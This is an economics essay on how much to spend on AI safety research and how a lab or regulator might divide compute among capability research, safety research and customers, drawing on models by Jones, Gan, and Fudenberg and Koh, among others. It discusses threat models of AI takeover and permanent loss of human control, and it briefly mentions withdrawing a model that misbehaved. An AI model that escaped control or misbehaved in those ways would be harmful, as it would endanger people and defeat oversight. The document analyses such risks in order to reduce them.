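People often pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and governments use those payments to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. Nobody sells protection from an AI catastrophe, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same method to it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* His calculation is the strongest reply to the claim that safety research can't be priced, because it requires only a value for the lives at stake.

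### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, and is a poor guide to what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* currently sets it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

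Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the risk is spread over two decades, this comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

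Jones's calculation includes only people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to future generations. They consider this an advantage, since arguments based on future generations can require extreme sacrifices that a democratic government couldn't impose.

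### Jones's model

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and protection against a single danger that arrives after ten years and may kill everyone. If they spend n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

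Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, 1 percent in the baseline. φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, which Jones sets at half. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, also half. Spending a year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent. At the best budget, people value the drop in risk from the last dollar spent as much as the consumption they give up for it.

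Jones's baseline answer is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
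| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The last row adds a future generation as large as the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP without a future generation and 18.4 percent with one. It was zero in 33 percent of the simulations without a future generation and in 15 percent of those with one.

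### A problem with the units

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. If all ten years count, the best level of spending is zero in every row of the table except the last, where it is 4.9 percent of GDP. It would also be zero in most of the simulations that leave out future generations.

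Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction if the existential risk is larger than 1 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of that risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a risk of 5 percent and the other baseline values unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

### Effectiveness decides the answer

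In Jones's original model, the best spending is approximately zero when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of eliminating the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6 and the left side is 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, or the removable fraction one-fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

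With the units corrected, T drops out of the condition and the baseline figure is 0.3. Even with a 5 percent risk, the best amount to spend is zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 28 percent of the removable risk. So someone who is sure that AI is dangerous could still conclude that spending on safety research is wasteful.

Jones has no evidence for his value of ξ. He assumes it is 50 percent in the baseline and treats every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely in the simulations. He ends his August 2025 slides by asking which mitigation strategies are effective. Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

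### Is extinction as bad as the sum of its deaths?

Jones assumes that everyone dying is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares this assumption with what governments spend on asteroid defence. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the ten-year risk of an asteroid killing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that avoids about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $750,000 per life. Jones's equivalent figure is $7.5 million, because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives.

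Low spending may mean that people care less about extinction than Jones assumes, but Chevalier also suggests that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge. Asteroid budgets would then be a poor guide to what people would want if they understood the risk. Adding up the deaths could also understate the loss, because it leaves out everything that would have happened beyond the lifetimes of people now alive.

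In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari also questions whether a decision should be based on an average probability when nobody knows the probability. A cautious planner might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. That planner would use an initial risk closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, but should also consider the worst plausible estimate of how effective the spending would be, which could be zero.

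### How much risk would be worth taking?

Jones takes the development of AI as given. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In their scenarios, AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, it may still fail to correct its goals as circumstances change, with probability p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

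p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, p(doom) is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner treat such numbers as illustrations and calculate the largest risk that a planner acting for humanity would tolerate. In the case below, a safe takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent, and an unsafe takeover kills everyone immediately. Risk aversion is η from Weitzman's model.

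| Risk aversion η | Tolerated risk, Growiec and Prettner | Tolerated risk if a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Risk aversion matters so much because utility has an upper limit when η is above 1. Raising consumption from 100 to 10,000 times the subsistence level doubles utility when η is 1, but adds only 10 percent when η is 1.5 and 1 percent when it is 2. With η above 1, faster growth therefore adds little to the utility of people who are already well off, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

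The last column shows a recalculation that changes a less visible assumption, the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Jones's $10 million value of life, spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, implies about 4.5 times. With the lower value, more cautious planners still tolerate less risk, but they no longer reject nearly all of it.

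Jones reports a similar pattern from his 2024 study of AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year. People with η = 1 would accept a 33 percent risk of extinction, and those with η of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with η = 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent, since without it they would face a higher risk of dying from disease.

Growiec and Prettner calculate willingness to pay only for η = 1. In the same case, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. For a risk p, growth rate g and discount rate ρ, their method gives

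share of consumption = 1 − e^(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

where C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence. With the lower value of life, the share is still 77 percent, mostly because people would be protecting a future with 30 percent growth. The figure is the value of removing the risk completely, so it doesn't show how much safety research to fund. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on it, but that conclusion also requires the spending to work.

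### From a social value to a compute budget

The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 is therefore worth $340 billion to the United States alone. A developer could multiply the $3,400 trillion by the reduction in extinction risk from a unit of compute and enter the result in μ as the expected return on safety research.

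This valuation depends only on the expected number of deaths, not on variance, so a 1 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 1 percent of the population. The calculation therefore provides no information about the covariances that gave safety research its share of compute in the imaginary lab.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year, on safety. If half of this paid for compute and the rest for staff and other costs, the compute budget would be $50 billion a year. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $40 billion a year. If safety research takes 4 percent of that, or $1.6 billion, Jones's budget would pay for about 30 times as much. If Anthropic did a fifth of the work under that budget, it would need $10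 billion of compute a year, or a quarter of its total.

Each year's $100 billion is worth its cost to Americans only if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 34,000. If the initial risk is 1 percent, Jones's baseline effectiveness implies a reduction of about one in 87,000, which is too small to justify the spending. The spending is justified if the initial risk is 5 percent, because the reduction is then one in 17,000. A developer cannot check either figure. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both.

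Even a developer that knew how effective its research was would have little financial reason to use the social value, because limited liability caps its shareholders' losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the race between labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab prefers to keep going even though all might be better off slowing down.

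Markets do reward some safety work, though profit is a much lower standard than Jones's. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that pay a provider for access to its AI model and then compete for customers. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, and the provider can benefit from safer models even if accidents don't hurt its own reputation.

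Jones suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. A government has more reason than a company to take its citizens' lives into account, but Chevalier points out that it would pay the whole cost of research that also protects people in other countries. Those countries could leave the spending to that government, much as most countries leave asteroid defence to the United States and Europe.

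## The pacing proposals of 2026 and models that minimise hazard

In 2026 several groups proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up, an approach they call pacing the frontier. Most of their proposals limit how fast a company develops AI, how it divides its compute, or how much risk it may take, without needing a price for safety research. Economists have started to model these rules, and in the most detailed model a regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe directly instead of weighing return against variance.

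### Four ways to slow a frontier company

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied in August with proposals for the United States alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has four options:

- **A pause.** Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, including internal ones. A regulator could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute for customers.
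- **Minimum compute shares.** Companies give, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research. At most 5 percent is left for capability research.
- **A lag.** Companies may use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A cap on risk.** Each company must keep its existential risk below a limit such as 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors with the access of an employee.

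The minimum shares apply to all the compute a company has at the time, so safety research would grow with the company, which OpenAI's 2023 pledge did not require. Most research probably mixes safety and capability, which has made every figure for safety compute doubtful. Auditors wouldn't have to separate the two, because they would only check that the company had published the code and results from its safety compute, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that did capability research on this compute would pay the full cost and share the findings with its competitors.

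Publication could also make safety experiments less relevant to a company's real models, because the company may keep its best production code out of them to avoid leaking it. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a share of about 5 percent, low enough that little harm would follow if all of it went to capability research. It also expects even honest safety work to advance capability somewhat. Its projections assume that 25 percent of compute in safety research does so as much as another 5 percent in capability research would.

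The group considers the cap on risk the best option if regulators can carry it out well. Fixed compute shares add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the danger is greatest later. A cap also rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that has misbehaved. But it depends on the judgment of assessors. Companies will press them for lower estimates, and a government could use them against a company it dislikes.

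The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example with three companies and 18 months of development. Each company has a 99 percent chance of getting through each month without a catastrophe, so the chance that all three get through all 18 months is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 42 percent. The group itself estimates that unrestricted development would carry a 75 percent risk, and that such a regime could reduce it to around 40 percent without losing the US lead over China.

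A cap on monthly risk doesn't fix the total, however, because slower development lasts for more months. Over 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of 60 percent. Keeping the total at 42 percent would require a cap of about 0.6 percent. Both caps are far above the risk that other industries accept. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

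### Amodei's essay and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe it as a call to slow capability research so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. According to Gan, Amodei thinks a slowdown could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing, and that they can now achieve much more in that time because they have better models. If he is right about productivity, each month of delay adds more protection than it would have earlier, but he gives no figure that a regulator could use.

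The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The six AI and chip companies that signed it agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have internal teams check that the controls work, let independent auditors assess them, and have a board committee oversee the results. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. It also sets no minimum compute for safety research, so a company could comply while devoting almost none to it.

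### Gan's model of capability, knowledge and hazard

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), Gan models a lab during a takeoff period, in which AI speeds up its own development. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. At that speed, the period lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's example.

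Let F be the lab's capability, which rises from 0 to 1, K its total compute, and x and s the shares for capability and safety research. The model has three main equations:

pace of capability = φ(F) × √(xK)

monthly growth of safety knowledge = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of capability] × e^(−S)

Progress accelerates in the first equation for two reasons. Compute K doubles every six months, and φ(F), the productivity of research, rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. The lab therefore takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 months to do the rest.

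Safety knowledge, S, accumulates and never wears out. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, and a year removes 64 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has already deployed.

The hazard equation separates two dangers. State hazard, h(F), comes from operating a model at the current level of capability, so it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard, k(F), comes from moving to a stronger model, which might behave in unexpected ways. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Slower development adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, but it gives safety knowledge more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive. With Gan's inputs, the benefit of this extra time usually outweighs the added state hazard.

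The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to H = 1.39. Gan assumes that three quarters of this hazard arises in the second half of the capability range, which development at full speed covers in the last three months.

A regulator who only wanted to minimise H might leave too little compute for customers and capability research, so Gan adds two limits. The service budget caps the value of the services customers lose. Gan's main figure for this cap is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period at full speed, or about two months' worth. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This limit represents the threat from a foreign rival, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped.

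### What the service budget buys

The simplest policy moves compute from customers to safety research and keeps the shares constant. Gan values services by the square root of their quantity, so customers who lose 11.5 percent of that value keep 0.885², or 78 percent, of their compute. Their share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and safety research's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

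The same budget buys more if safety research gets its compute early:

| Policy, with capability research at 50% | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | the rest | 51.0% |

The two-stage policy switches after about 12 months. Knowledge gained in that year protects against nearly all the hazard, because most of the danger is still ahead. Customers also lose less than the cut in their compute suggests, because total compute is still small and the models are still weak. The first 12 months provide only about 43 percent of the value of all services in the 18 months.

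Even the best of these policies leaves a chance of catastrophe slightly above one half. Under Gan's formulas, the AI Futures Project's split of 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety research and 5 percent for capability research would reduce the chance to about 12 percent, but the takeoff period would last 33 months, three more than the deadline allows. If the safety work has the spillover the group expects, the period would shorten to about 28 months, which meets the deadline.

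### Who should give up the compute

Extra compute for safety research can also come from capability research. At the constant shares above, moving one percentage point of compute from capability to safety research delays the end of the takeoff period by only about three days (0.11 months). The move removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the point from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to accumulate.

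But delay affects customers too. They wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. How much this matters depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. Gan compares two cases by the cumulative hazard removed per unit of services lost:

| Customers' share after the takeoff period | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capability research |
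|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed compute, the compute for extra safety research should come from them, because finishing on time is worth a lot to them. If they can't use any of the freed compute, some should also come from capability research. The two sources are equally good when the customers' later share is 63.5 percent.

Other inputs can settle the matter whatever customers are able to use:

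| Input | Baseline | Capability research should pay | Customers should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share at full speed | 50% | above 64% | below 42% |
| Power of compute that sets the pace of research | 0.5 | below 0.31 | above 0.85 |
| Power of quantity that sets the value of services | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Service budget | 11.5% | above 30.2% | – |

The first two rows reflect what the lab loses from delay. If a lab already puts most of its compute into capability research, or if research speed barely responds to compute, taking a little away hardly slows that research. The last two rows reflect how much customers miss lost compute. As their share shrinks, each further cut hurts them more, so a regulator with a large budget should eventually turn to capability research.

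Real companies fall on both sides of these limits. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. Not all of that spending was on capability research, though, so capability research's share could still be below 64 percent. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is close to Gan's baseline, where the best source of extra safety compute depends on how much compute customers could use.

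With the baseline inputs, the timing of safety research matters more than where its compute comes from. Moving safety research earlier with compute taken from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.7 percentage points, and allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9. But if capability research starts with 65 percent of the compute and customers can't use the compute those cuts free, allowing the cuts lowers the chance by another 8.5 points.

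### Choosing shares without knowing what safety research achieves

Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by choosing shares before finding out how productive safety research is. The regulator considers 13 possible versions of the technology and must pick one set of constant shares that keeps to the service budget and the deadline in all of them. For each version, Gan compares the chance of catastrophe under these shares with the chance under the best constant shares for someone who knew that version was true. The difference is called regret.

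With an 11.5 percent budget, and customers able to use all the freed compute, the regulator chooses 50 percent for capability research and 14.5 percent for safety research. These are five of the 13 versions:

| Version of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen shares | Regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
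| 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Also advances capability, and benefits from growth in total compute | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

Across the ten versions without spillover, regret at this budget is at most 0.15 points, whatever customers can use later. A regulator with a fixed budget should spend nearly all of it on safety research whether that research is strong or weak, so learning its productivity would hardly change the choice. The risk still depends on that productivity, though. If it is a quarter of what Gan assumes, catastrophe is almost certain even though the chosen shares are still the best available.

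Spillover is different because it changes how much safety research fits within the regulator's budget. If safety research also speeds up capability research, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less. An informed regulator would use the savings for more safety research, while one who can't count on them has to leave part of the budget unused. In Gan's spillover versions, safety compute advances capability one fifth as much as capability compute does, the same ratio the AI Futures Project assumes.

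These results look very different from those for the imaginary lab, where one extra percentage point of expected return more than tripled safety research's share. The main reason is that Gan's regulator starts with a budget. The hard part of valuing safety research is deciding how much customers should sacrifice for a lower chance of catastrophe, and the model takes that decision as given. A regulator who had to choose the budget would care a great deal whether the money would reduce the risk by one percentage point or by twenty.

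### Promising a limit on risk

Productivity is also crucial when a regulator promises to limit risk. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a 12-month limit on delay. The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all compute went to safety research at the assumed productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If productivity is below 57 percent (17.2/30) of the assumed value, no policy can keep both promises.

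That calculation leaves no compute for building the final model, so 57 percent is necessary but might not be enough. Gan constructs a policy that works when productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. For the first year, all compute goes to safety research. By then the lab's total compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it uses the rest for more safety research. Customers get no compute until the 30-month period ends. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work between 57 and 69 percent.

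A guarantee therefore requires evidence that safety research is at least moderately productive. Better evidence also reduces what customers lose under the guarantee. A regulator who can rule out only productivity below 69 percent must impose a policy that makes customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the assumed value, the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

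Minimum compute shares fix the dates at which capability arrives, but the risk still varies with productivity. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the delay varies instead. Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months at half the assumed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. If safety research achieves nothing, fixed shares can raise the risk, because the lab spends longer with dangerous models. In that case, a version of the minimum shares that uses the full year of delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8.

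The ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies that keep to the ceiling carry much less risk than this because their hazard is near it only briefly. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly.

### Hazard instead of variance

The aim of Gan's regulator resembles Roy's safety-first rule, applied to the whole takeoff period and limited by a budget. It uses no λ and no table of covariances. Safety research receives compute because it lowers the hazard, which makes it self-protection rather than a hedge.

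Variance would be misleading here, as it can be whenever prevention makes a likely loss less likely. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and no catastrophe as 0, reducing the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.25. Someone who judged safety research by whether it reduced variance would conclude that it had made things worse.

Under both approaches, the best allocation makes the last unit of compute worth the same in every use that can be freely adjusted. In Gan's model, this rule spreads compute across uses because each has diminishing returns, even though the regulator gets no benefit from diversification. With square-root returns, each use's share is proportional to the square of a number that measures its value. If those numbers are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, the shares are 67, 17 and 17 percent.

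These values also change over time, whereas Markowitz's formula gives one set of shares for one period. The value of safety knowledge depends on how much hazard remains, so it falls during the takeoff period, while the value of the customers' share rises as the stock of compute grows and models improve. The best policies therefore begin with a lot of safety research and end with little, though a catastrophe at any point ends the process.

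This structure is more suitable, but it needs inputs that nobody has measured. The 75 percent risk is the AI Futures Project's judgment. So is the 40 percent figure, which Gan treated as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and used to set the productivity of safety research. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gave a median of only 5 or 10 percent. The twelve-stage policy reduces a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 13.8 percent, and a risk of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The choice between customers and capability research stays the same, because it depends on ratios of hazards.

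Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because an advanced AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the final model's state hazard instead persists and falls only as knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is above 99 percent with the shares chosen under ignorance. Whether the danger ends with takeoff affects the risk more than anything the regulator does with an 11.5 percent budget.

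The allocation model contains one lab, which follows the rule and has no aims of its own. The model represents the lab's rival only as a deadline, so the rival can't speed up, slow down or respond to what the lab does.

### Rivals that respond

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* warns against spreading resources over more firms. Its model includes competing firms, but each chooses between speed and safety only once. Two models from autumn 2026 give a more detailed account of why companies race and what might stop them.

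In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs in the same takeoff period. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have. When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a single rule that bound all three and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent.

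At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083. The labs in Gan's model discount future profits by 0.25 percent a month, and each counts only a third of the hazard it creates. Without a prize, a lab would therefore accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by more than 0.0075. The labs refuse the delay even though it would lower hazard by about eleven times that much, and in the model only the contest for the prize can explain their refusal.

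A portfolio model would include the prize in the expected return on capability research. This is correct for a single lab, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab takes the prize from another. Returns estimated during a race would therefore overstate what the labs would lose by slowing down together.

Because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would put half their compute into capability research, the 18 months is an assumption and isn't evidence for the model. The 69 months is a result, but an extreme one. By the model's formula, it means giving capability research about 0.06 percent of compute, so the research finishes only because total compute grows.

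The policy comparisons are more useful. Requiring every racing lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, because the labs are still racing. Restraint by a single lab, such as Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model, achieves much less than a common rule because rivals slow down only partly. The accord doesn't slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk by improving safety work. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

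Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. In their model, two firms each choose a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1. They can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other has done. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

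Take the simplest version, in which λ is constant, and let r be the discount rate. Starting level with safety, racing together forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each firm, relative to its current profit. Keeping pace with safety is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is better for both when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Of the two outcomes, only racing is stable below this level. Above it, the firms can sustain a slowdown, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. They can also remain stuck in a race, because a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rival. Racing stops being stable only when λ is above (1 − g)α.

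With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.6 could lead to either outcome. If safety advanced at three quarters of the maximum speed, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the race would no longer be stable at that hazard. Faster safety research therefore both reduces the danger and makes each firm more willing to wait. A small hazard always leads to a race, even if a disaster would be terrible for everyone else, because the firms count only their own profits.

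Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, so a firm that breaks a slowdown can build up a lead before its rival notices. For hazards in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can survive only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough, provided the hazard has an upper limit below (1 − g)α. They suggest letting independent evaluators track companies' internal progress and disclose it. The accord's auditors could do this if their findings about unreleased models reached the other companies quickly, but a confidential report to the audited company's board would not inform its rivals.
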